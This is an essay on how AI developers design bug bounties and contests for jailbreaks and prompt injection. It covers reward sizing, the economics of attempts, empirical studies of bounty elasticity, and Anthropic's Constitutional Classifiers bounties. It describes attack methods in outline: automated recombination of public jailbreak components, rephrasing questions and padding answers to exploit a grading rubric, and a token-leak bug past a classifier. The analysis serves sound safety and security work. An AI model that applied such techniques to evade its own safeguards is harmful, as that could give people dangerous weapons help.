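# Designing bounties and contests for attacks on AI models: rewards, attempt limits and the variety of attacks they produce

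## What a bounty on an AI model pays for, and how it differs from a software bug bounty

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays outside researchers up to $35,000 for a new technique that makes Claude models answer a set of harmful questions about biology. Researchers apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and attack a free copy of the live model and its safety filters.

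A bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay for each report that meets stated criteria. Red teamers take up the offer by attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Their attacks on AI models are mainly jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help or content its safeguards should withhold, and a universal jailbreak is one technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Indirect prompt injection targets AI agents, which are models that browse, read mail or run programs for a user. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Each try at an attack is an attempt, and an attempt that the red teamer sends in for judging is a submission. A submission is a break if the judges find that it made the model do what the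 rules forbid.

The bounty format comes from software security, where companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws. Most of the difficulty in designing a bounty for an AI model arises where software bounty practices don't apply.

### How a software bug bounty works

Anthropic also runs an ordinary software bounty, and its May 2026 rules show how such programs work. The company first publishes a scope, a list of what it will and won't pay for. It pays for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, and its many exclusions include denial-of-service attacks, phishing of its staff and physical break-ins. A researcher's report must include reproducible steps and a working proof of concept. Anthropic pays nothing if the report lacks the detail it needs to reproduce the problem.

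The next step is triage, which means checking incoming reports to decide which are valid, new and serious. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and reserves the right to close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI systems. When reports are duplicates, meaning they describe the same weakness, Anthropic pays only for the first one it can fully reproduce. Vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause earn a single bounty, so a researcher can't be paid several times for finding the same mistake.

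The reward then depends on how severe the flaw is. OpenAI pays a base bounty of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in its core products and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). High-quality reports earn a multiplier, since a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug for the engineers fixing it.

The engineers write a patch, and then the finder can publish. Anthropic asks researchers to keep quiet until it gives written permission to speak, and in return promises not to sue those who follow its rules (a "safe harbour"). Security teams that report flaws to other companies usually set a disclosure deadline, and those deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws. Google's Project Zero team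 will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. These deadlines apply to the companies that receive the reports, not to Anthropic's handling of reports from outsiders. Still, they show that the industry assumes a flaw can be fixed within weeks.

### The same steps for an AI model

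A model that answers a forbidden question is still doing what its developer built it to do, while a flaw in code lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a feature and needs protections against exploitation at scale. The developer therefore has to specify which answers or actions it regards as harm. Google (2023), in its first criteria for AI products, excluded harm that other tools already make possible, such as answers to harmful questions that anyone can find online. OpenAI (2026) likewise excludes rude language and easily searchable information from its public Safety Bug Bounty. Anthropic sets a narrower scope for its biology programme, giving accepted participants a fixed list of questions.

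Google's staff found during their first year of AI bounties that a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough to reproduce an issue. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, gives three reasons: the same input to the same model may produce different responses, closely related models differ in subtle ways, and an issue can disappear and return as the company retunes the model. Staff who can't reproduce a report can't tell whether the report is wrong, they are making a mistake, or the behaviour occurs only once in a hundred tries.

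If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, then all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* = 0.01, a hundred tries all fail about 37% of the time, and it takes roughly 300 tries to be 95% sure of seeing the attack work at least once, compared with five when *p* = 0.5.

OpenAI's public safety bounty requires that the hijacking of an agent be reproducible at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this bar is far too high, because the right vulnerability can do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. The objection seems correct about the danger. An attacker who plants an injection in a thousand inboxes can expect to hijack about ten agents even if it works only 1% of the time. The 50% threshold is a reasonable way to limit OpenAI's work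 of checking reports, but it is much less useful as a measure of harm.

Paying only the first person to report a flaw requires knowing when two reports describe the same flaw. With jailbreaks this is often unclear, because a weakness is usually a family of prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how its team broke known jailbreaks into basic components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against leading models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, probably describing the same experiment, reports tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four models, all from combinations of simple public techniques.

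An attacker who can use or leave out each of just ten such blocks has 1,023 possible combinations. A developer that counts every working combination as new could owe a thousand bounties for one afternoon of automated search. If it counts the whole family as one, the second researcher gets nothing, even for a combination that gets past a filter the first researcher never tested. The software rule of one bounty per underlying cause doesn't solve this, because nobody can identify the cause the way an engineer can identify a faulty line of code. Google gave this difficulty as one of its reasons for excluding jailbreaks altogether.

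**Severity.** For software, the assessor asks what the flaw lets an intruder do to the system that contains it. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, as Google noted, so the assessor has to ask what the answer would let that user do elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that scores four things:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
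- how many distinct offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

A score of zero on the first axis ends the assessment, regardless of the other three. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes, for the sake of the example, that a model jailbroken into finding it that month would have supplied something no other tool could. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it. The same behaviour can therefore get a different grade at a different time, so a developer can't grade a type of jailbreak just once.

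A jailbreak's breadth is also a poor measure of its severity. According to AI Frontiers, an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. A bounty that paid only for universal jailbreaks would not have rewarded it.

Software bounties pay by severity band, whereas Anthropic's biology programme pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. An expert therefore has to read the answers before anyone gets paid.

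Engineers can't fix an AI model by correcting a faulty line of code. The developer can retrain the model, or it can add or widen a filter, usually a second AI system called a classifier that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Both remedies are matters of degree. Anthropic says it widened the "safety margin" of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which catches more harmful requests but also refuses more innocent ones. Google suspected that any given model might have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them might be infeasible. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts only issues that can be addressed through a clear set of steps because, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the company wants to reward bug fixes, not requests for general product improvements.

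Since a jailbreak report doesn't reliably lead to a repair, the aims Anthropic lists suggest that a developer is paying largely for information. Besides finding universal jailbreaks, Anthropic wants to assess continuously how well its safeguards hold, test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and provide one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. A month in which skilled people try and fail would also be informative, but only if the developer knows how many of them tried and how hard.

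Google applies its usual disclosure policy to AI reports. It asks for reasonable notice and time to fix the issue, but says "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic's biology programme is stricter. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not publish any jailbreak without permission, even a resolved one, and Anthropic sets no date after which they may. One argument for this is that close variants of an attack may still work after the developer has dealt with the original. However, it also means that other developers and researchers learn nothing from the find. AI Frontiers argues that outsiders need far better channels for reporting jailbreaks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes one attempt to provide them, an open-source reporting tool called FLARE-AI, whose makers worked with 49 experts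 from 32 organisations.

### Four forms of scheme

An open standing bounty takes reports from the public with no closing date. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, takes reports of hijacked agents this way. A private vetted bounty admits only applicants the developer has approved, normally under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI runs its Bio Bounty Program for universal jailbreaks this way (OpenAI, 2026). A contest is a time-limited event with a fixed prize pool, awarded for rank, number of breaks or being first. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In a pay-per-message game, such as Freysa in 2024, players pay for each message they send to an AI agent that guards a pot of money.

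Bounties, contests and pay-per-message games divide the financial risk differently. The organiser of a bounty pays no rewards if nobody succeeds and an open-ended amount if many people do, while every participant risks working for nothing. A contest caps the organiser's total payout, but each participant's earnings then depend on how well the others do. In a pay-per-message game, players cover part of the cost, which should discourage idle attempts but may also discourage patient exploration.

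### From software flaws to jailbreaks

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the bounty it opened in 2023, and the Spanish security blogger Chema Alonso noted in July 2026 that ChatGPT's bounty still excluded them (*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, El lado del mal, 2026). Google, which has run its software bounty continuously since November 2010, extended it to generative AI in October 2023 with the same exclusion. Over the following year, Google received more than 140 reports, acted on about one in six, and paid out more than $50,000. That rate is close to the one across Google's bounties generally, which suggests that the process for handling software bugs works well enough for AI once jailbreaks are excluded.

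Payment for jailbreaks began in earnest in August 2024, when Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had already been running an invite-only bounty for safety issues in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the case in reporting that no tech company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a second round in May 2025. Both rounds tested safeguards that the company had not yet released. Its current programme mainly targets the live system and has no end date.

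OpenAI followed in July 2025 with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which asked for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. A year later the company made its biology bounty permanent and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

### Which developers offer what

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers on bounties for universal jailbreaks. Most of its entries are now out of date, and OpenAI's was outdated within the month. The later terms below come from the developers' own pages, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

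| Developer | July 2025 | Latest terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak | Up to $35,000, biology only, vetted (March 2026); a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Early access for safety researchers, no payments announced | $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, vetted (July 2026); public safety bounty without jailbreaks (March 2026) |
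| Google DeepMind | Rewards for some attacks on models, jailbreaks excluded | Up to $20,000, jailbreaks still excluded (October 2025) |
| Meta | Privacy and security issues only | Bounties also cover "catastrophic risk factors" (July 2026) |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | No bounty among the advances that the Future of Life Institute lists (July 2026) |

The last row is weak evidence because a list of advances may be incomplete. The entry for cyber jailbreaks is also uncertain, because Alonso calls the programme a bounty but Anthropic invited submissions in its announcement without naming a reward. Google's position has changed least. In late 2024 it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, and a year later it still excluded jailbreaks from its dedicated AI bounty, though it encourages people to report them.

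A company can also run a bounty that pays few people. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities by June 2026, with a recent average payout of $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but allows that too few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may be sparing with its money. The number of rewards is consistent with all three explanations.

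### The organiser's choices

Whoever sets up a scheme has to decide, in roughly this order:

1. How large the reward should be.
2. What counts as a payable break, including which questions or actions are in scope and how reliably the attack has to work.
3. How to divide the money: to the first finder, by rank, or per break.
4. Whether to set an attempt limit, a cap on how many attempts or submissions a participant may make, in total or per unit of time. The attempt cost belongs to the same decision. It is what one more attempt costs the participant in fees, lost points, time or tokens (the units of text, words or parts of words, in which developers count and charge for model use).
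5. Who judges the reports, and how quickly the money follows.
6. Who may take part, what they must keep secret, and whether they may use automated attackers.
7. How to measure what came in. The attack success rate, breaks divided by attempts, gives one figure. Attack diversity is a separate one: how many distinct techniques a set of attacks contains and how evenly the attacks are spread over them. A scheme can collect a thousand breaks that all use the same trick.

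## Setting the size of the reward

A red teamer who is deciding whether to make one more attempt has to compare its cost with what it might earn. The attempt is worth making while

*p* × *s* × *R* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *s* is the chance that the break is new and the developer accepts it, *R* is the reward and *c* is the attempt cost.

Suppose the reward is $25,000, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, and half of all successful breaks are new and acceptable. One more attempt is then worth, on average, 0.00001 × 0.5 × $25,000, or 12.5 cents. That equals 15 seconds of work for somebody who values their time at $30 an hour, so it only makes sense to continue with automated attempts that cost less than 12.5 cents each.

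Doubling the reward, as OpenAI did when it went from $25,000 to $50,000, raises the value of an attempt to 25 cents. Halving *s* lowers it to 6.25 cents, and doing both leaves it unchanged. A larger reward can easily lower *s*, because it attracts more people, and the more people search for the same weaknesses, the more likely it is that somebody else has already reported a given one. A developer can also raise *s* without raising the reward, by being clearer about what it accepts. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.75 is worth as much to the red teamer as raising the reward from $25,000 to $37,500.

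*R* is the payment the red teamer expects, which may be lower than the advertised one. The Register (2026) reported that a researcher received $297 through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other companies. The researcher had expected more, but the payout amounts changed after the report was submitted.

The formula leaves out risk. Someone who makes 100,000 attempts at these odds still has a 37% chance of finding nothing, so anyone who depends on the income will want better than break-even terms. The formula also leaves out differences in skill. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, which models bounties on blockchain software as a simple contest, assumes participants of different abilities who each decide whether a costly search is worthwhile. An expert has a higher *p* than a beginner but usually also a higher *c*, because the expert could earn more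 per hour elsewhere. An organiser therefore can't tell from the formula alone which of them a bigger reward will attract. The available data on that come from software.

### How reports respond to price

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for two web browsers over three years. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, an average of roughly $1,160, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 bounties for Firefox, an average of roughly $3,000. Google therefore got more than two and a half times as many paid reports for about the same money. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per bounty, while Google paid from $500 to $10,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*.

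One explanation is that people who look for software flaws for bounties care more about the top prize than the average one. But the browsers differ in other ways too, so a comparison of two programmes can't isolate the effect of the pay scale. Mozilla has since given up the flat fee. It paid an average of $2,775 per bug between 2017 and 2019, most often $4,000, and its *Client Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $20,000.

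The Chrome and Firefox bounty programmes were cheap for what they produced. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Rewards cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one developer on a browser security team, according to Network Computing's report on the study. The reward costs exclude staff time spent on triage.

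Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, studied many more programmes, on HackerOne and on the Chinese platform Wooyun. They found that HackerOne programmes with higher rewards received more reports. However, many hunters also contributed to programmes that paid nothing, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*. The correlation between rewards and reports is hard to interpret, because a famous company with a lot of software can afford high rewards but would attract hunters even without them.

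Price elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the reward, is a more useful number for an organiser. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, made what they describe as the first academic estimate of it. They used private records from HackerOne, where Ng worked, covering August 2014 to January 2020, with over 3,800 monthly observations and more than 50,000 valid reports. In their main regression, an increase of one in the logarithm of the bounty is associated with 0.79 more valid reports a month. The median programme receives four a month, so the elasticity is 0.79 / 4, or about 0.2. Their overall range is 0.1 to 0.2.

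At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings in about 15% more reports. The organiser also pays the doubled reward for reports it would have received anyway, so its total bill rises by about 130%. Each additional report therefore costs almost nine times the old reward.

Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated the elasticity, because they had no measure of bug severity. Severe bugs earn higher bounties and take longer to find, so a month with a high average bounty may have few reports for reasons unrelated to hunters' motivation. Another weakness is that they used instrumental variables (a method for separating cause from correlation) for the number of new programmes and for how quickly companies resolve reports, but not for the bounty. If companies raise their bounties when reports decline, the estimate will understate the effect of money.

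### Google's increase of July 2024

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies what happened when Google raised rewards in its main bounty. In July 2024 Google increased the maximum reward for bugs in the top tier, which covers domains with global impact, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, had records of 957 bugs from 487 researchers between January 2023 and December 2024. They chose that period because competing programmes changed little and few hunters were using AI tools yet.

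| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The monthly counts in the last row are calculated from the shares that Wang and colleagues published. They imply that the top-tier elasticity is based on fewer than thirty bugs, so 7.24 is best read as "large" rather than as a precise estimate. The elasticity for all bugs, however, is almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's, even though the two studies used different programmes and methods.

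The Google data also show that the extra money mostly changed which bugs people looked for, which the older study couldn't show. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which ranks below Tier 0 and Tier 1, fell by about half. Google's average payment rose from about $1,500 to about $4,200 per bug, so it spent about $148,000 more each month for 13 more bugs, or around $11,500 per additional bug. That would be a poor deal if all bugs were equally valuable, but it looks much better if the extra money is seen as paying for three more top-tier bugs a month.

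To see how much of this the reward caused, Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 beyond any existing trend. They found one for top-tier bugs (p-value 0.028) but no clear one for the total. Valuable bugs did not rise significantly in two other Google bounties that had kept their rewards unchanged, which is evidence that the higher reward had an effect. But the average payment in those two also rose, by 76%, because the mix of bugs changed, so the elasticities partly reflect the mix as well as the reward. When Wang and colleagues left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separately announced programme in October 2024, the increase in the total disappeared but the increase in top-tier and exceptional reports remained.

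The number of newcomers each month stayed roughly constant, but they now included a small group who were unusually productive, and existing hunters found more of the valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of hunter. Incidental hunters report bugs they stumble on and need only enough money to make writing them up worthwhile, while professionals treat the work as a major source of income and go where it pays. HackerOne's programme managers had similarly told Sridhar and Ng that the size of the reward hardly affects beginners eager for exposure but does influence the best hackers.

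If this is right, an organiser should use extra money to raise the highest rewards and leave the lowest ones unchanged. It also has to choose carefully which findings earn the highest rewards. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, found that the flaws outside hunters report differ significantly from those attackers exploit. It recommends stronger incentives to look for the flaws attackers exploit.

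### What limits the effect of money

Hunters can care about money even when the elasticity is low. Both elasticity studies count valid reports and don't measure effort. If hunters work twice as long after a raise but the easy bugs are already gone, the number of reports barely changes. Sridhar and Ng conclude roughly that hunters don't care about money, but Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which hunters named rewards as one of their most important motivations.

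*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) measured how fast each hunter runs out of easy bugs, using 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Within one programme, the chance that a hunter finds a *k*-th bug is proportional to *k*^−1.85, while the hunter's total earnings by that point grow as *k*^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that shrinks as *k*^−0.45, so at the tenth bug it is about 35% of its value at the first. For a hunter who spreads the same work over all the programmes, the exponents are −1.05 and 1.24, so the expected payoff slowly grows.

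This explains why hunters move to newly opened programmes, where nobody has picked the easy bugs yet. It also shows that keeping them by paying more would be expensive. A hunter's total earnings would have to be about 70 times higher at the tenth bug than at the first to stop the payoff within one programme from falling, but in the data they were about 25 times higher. Maillart and colleagues had no figures for the cost of searching, which presumably rises too and would reduce the payoff further. They advise programmes to recruit new people continually, since each brings different skills, and to draw hunters' attention to major updates.

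**Competing programmes.** Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes receive fewer reports in months when more new ones open. Sridhar and Ng also estimated a negative effect, but it was not statistically significant. They suggest that the earlier result may reflect reverse causality, because companies may join the platform when they see existing programmes receiving many reports. But that would make launches coincide with more reports elsewhere, which would hide a negative effect rather than create one. New programmes therefore probably draw some reports away from existing ones. If so, part of what Google gained in 2024 may have come from other companies' programmes, and a reward increase that every company matched would achieve less.

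Exploit brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bug bounties do, according to Wang and colleagues, but only for a narrow selection of bugs. A developer can't realistically outbid them for those bugs. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, on the company's work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone doesn't control this market, and that defenders can shrink attackers' stockpiles more efficiently by paying for tools and techniques that help people discover flaws. Criminal buyers may matter too. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies receive about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the study's reference group. This may be because flaws in a bank are easy to turn into money, although banks may also just have better security.

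**Other work.** Few hunters can live on bounties. In the browser study, the typical recipient had earned a single reward. The security company Black Duck cites an analysis by another, Trail of Bits, in which the seven most successful participants in Facebook's bounty averaged $34,255 a year. Google's programmes pay better. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* puts their 2025 rewards at $17 million for more than 700 people, an average of at most about $24,000 each, though a few people earn much more than that and many earn less. For somebody with a well-paid security job, *c* includes evenings and weekends, and a moderate increase in the reward may not make up for losing them.

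Finding a vulnerability can impress employers and other hackers. According to Sridhar and Ng, hackers' engagement increases dramatically once companies start to publish the vulnerabilities found in their programmes. Permission to publish is therefore part of the reward, and it may cost the company less than cash. Practical matters also count. In HackerOne's *How Elastic Attracts and Retains Top Hackers Without Offering the Highest Bounties*, Douglas Day, a hacker who has managed the software company Elastic's bounty, says he judges programmes partly by the return on his time and partly by whether their scope is interesting.

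### Whether very high rewards backfire

Very high rewards might lead security staff to quit their jobs to hunt for bounties, or insiders to plant flaws and have an accomplice report them. None of the studies above tests whether either happens, so for now both risks have to be judged by the incentives involved.

The first worry looks weak for most employees. Finifter and colleagues assumed a salary of $100,000 for a browser security developer. To match that, a person would need four accepted universal jailbreaks a year at $25,000 each, or two at $50,000, without knowing whether any exist. The worry is more serious for the few most skilled people, who respond most to the size of the reward. But a developer that loses such a person to its own bounty still receives the reports, and it can offer the person a steadier arrangement. Sridhar and Ng describe a Google scheme that pays established hackers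 a retainer plus bonuses for results. One leading hacker told them he found the scheme attractive.

Planted flaws are a stronger objection in principle. An insider who knows where the flaw is has a *p* close to 1 and spends almost nothing on attempts, so nearly the whole reward is profit. The deterrent is the chance of getting caught, *d*, and the resulting loss, *L*, from a ruined career or prosecution. The fraud pays if (1 − *d*) × *R* is greater than *d* × *L*. With a reward of $100,000 and a loss of $500,000, it stops paying once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in six. Doubling the reward raises that threshold to two in seven.

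However, an organiser can raise *d* more easily than it can do without high rewards. It can bar staff and contractors from claiming, require a second person to review every change, and check who wrote the faulty code before it pays a large sum. These checks work less well for AI models, because an insider could simply tell a friend which requests the safety filter tends to miss, which would leave no faulty code to trace. A developer that offers large rewards for jailbreaks should probably worry more about leaks than about sabotage.

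A rising reward creates a different problem by encouraging people to delay their reports, which leaves weaknesses open for longer. Maillart and colleagues describe an auction, proposed by the researcher Andy Ozment, in which the reward starts low and grows steadily until somebody reports a bug. This lets the organiser discover the price instead of guessing it. But a hunter who already has a bug gains by holding it back as long as the reward's percentage growth each week exceeds the chance that somebody else reports it that week. If a $25,000 reward rises by $1,000 a week, waiting another week raises the hunter's expected reward whenever that chance is below about 4%. Hunters may also wait without an auction if a developer is known to raise its rewards every year, so it is safer to announce an increase only when it takes effect.

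### What should carry over to AI models

None of these studies measures how AI red teamers respond to the size of the reward. OpenAI's increase alone can't show this, because the company made its biology bounty permanent at the same time. Either change could explain a difference in the number of reports.

Some of the software findings should still apply, because they concern how skilled people divide their time. Professional red teamers can choose between several developers' bounties and contests like Gray Swan's, so they will probably move towards better pay and newer targets, as bug hunters do. A new model or safety filter is like a newly opened programme, so a developer can expect the most interest in the first weeks. The finding that money redirects experts more than it adds to the total is also likely to hold wherever a scheme has several levels of reward, but not where it offers one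 prize for one universal jailbreak, because there is no lower level to redirect experts from.

How strongly red teamers respond to higher rewards is much less certain. In software, the payoff to further searching falls partly because engineers fix the bugs that hunters report. Developers can rarely fix a jailbreak as completely, so *p* may fall more slowly, or rise after retraining. If so, red teamers would respond more to higher rewards than bug hunters do.

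Automation probably also makes effort more responsive to rewards. A person can't work twice as many hours because the reward has doubled, but can easily run twice as many automated attempts if each is now worth 25 cents instead of 12.5. The Google study covers, by design, only the period before AI tools became common in bug hunting, so its elasticities describe human effort. Wang and colleagues note that these tools had also brought an influx of worthless reports by 2025. A higher reward for AI attacks could attract more of them.

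Vetting and secrecy probably weaken the response to a higher reward. Where participants are vetted, a higher reward can't bring in new experts until the developer approves them, and productive newcomers were an important part of Google's gain. Participants who aren't allowed to publish, as in Anthropic's biology programme, also get little of the public recognition that keeps people contributing to unpaid software programmes, so cash has to make up for it.

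A developer could measure directly how participants respond to the size of the reward. It would have to change the reward while keeping the questions, rules and admitted participants the same, ideally by offering different amounts for comparable sets of questions at the same time. It would need to record attempts as well as breaks. Every attempt on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can see whether a higher reward made people try harder even when nobody succeeded, which wasn't possible in the software studies.

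## Deciding what counts as a payable break

An organiser can pay for any answer that violates its usage policy, for weaknesses in a named area such as biology or agent hijacking, or only for universal jailbreaks. A narrower criterion makes breaks harder to find, but the developer learns more from each one.

If any violation counts, red teamers will look for the easiest one that the rules accept. Each attempt has a high chance of success, so even a small reward can attract many reports, most of them about things the developer already knows. OpenAI long avoided this by not paying for reports about model behaviour. Its 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its bounties, sent these reports to a feedback form and offered no money for them, apart from occasional awards for academic research on model safety.

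Naming an area directs red teamers to the harm the developer fears most. But if a single forbidden answer is enough to get paid, they will still target the question in that area that the safeguards protect worst. A universal-jailbreak criterion prevents this by requiring the same technique to work on the hardest question too. It rewards general methods over tricks that depend on the wording of one question, but most participants will earn nothing unless the organiser also pays for partial success.

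### Anthropic's first bounty on its classifiers

Anthropic's bounties test a filter system called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"), uses a language model to generate examples of both, and trains classifiers on the examples. One classifier screens the user's message, and another screens the model's answer as it's generated and can cut it off.

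*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty, which offered up to $15,000 per report for breaking a prototype. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic speaks of "over 3,000 hours". The estimate relies on 69 participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

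Participants had to find one technique that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic graded the answers as follows:

1. It put each question to a "helpful-only" model, one without training to refuse harmful requests.
2. A language model listed the key information in those answers and merged the lists into a rubric, with one point for each item.
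3. Another language model scored the participant's answer against the rubric.
4. The answer counted as a break if it earned at least half the average score of the helpful-only answers.

For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed. The payment rose with the number of questions answered.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Anthropic set aside 28 reports, mostly because they were invalid or off topic, and nine of the remaining 85 contained answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report had more than five that qualified, and the best participant reached six across all of their reports.

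No report met the full criterion, but Anthropic still paid out $95,000. Almost $3,000 of that was for answering its survey about hours worked, and the remaining $92,000 or so was partial credit. The total comes to about $20 per estimated hour of work.

The grading rule also shaped the attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the rubric. They rephrased questions to look harmless, or got the model to write very long answers that earned points through volume. In one published comparison, a helpful-only answer scored 10 out of 12, while two submissions consisting largely of general laboratory procedure scored 5 and 8. Sharma and colleagues reviewed both submissions manually and judged them less useful to an attacker than the helpful-only answer. Some of the partial credit therefore probably rewarded exploiting the grading rather than the classifiers.

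The paper acknowledges another drawback of paying at half the detail. A participant whose answer passed had no financial reason to find a stronger attack, so the results may understate what the participants could do.

The most dangerous-looking report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it involved a software error that sent participants up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a defeat of the classifier, though the difference wouldn't have mattered to a real attacker. Asking participants for forbidden answers, however they got them, exposed the error, which a bounty only for ways to fool the classifier might have missed.

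### The public demonstration of February 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week. Participants faced eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed them whether the model's answer was detailed enough to pass.

According to Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Anthropic's chart also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out those who tried but didn't pass it.

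Anthropic offered no money at first. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody had passed all eight by the end of the fifth day, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. The prizes may have encouraged them, or the entrants may just have needed that long.

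The team of two had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entrant's technique borderline, because it required feeding the model parts of the answer to the last question and making substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two entrants' methods weren't universal, though one of them won the $10,000 for passing first. Anthropic added $25,000 for the two successful entrants who had won neither prize, which brought the total to $55,000.

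Under the announced rules, those two would have received nothing, even though they had obtained detailed answers to every question. Anthropic's decision was generous, but it could have influenced people's effort only if they had expected it.

### Why one system fell and the other didn't

| | First bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, invited | 339, open entry |
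| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Duration | About two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry per report | Automated grader at each level |
| Payment | Up to $15,000 per report, with partial credit | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to succeed |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

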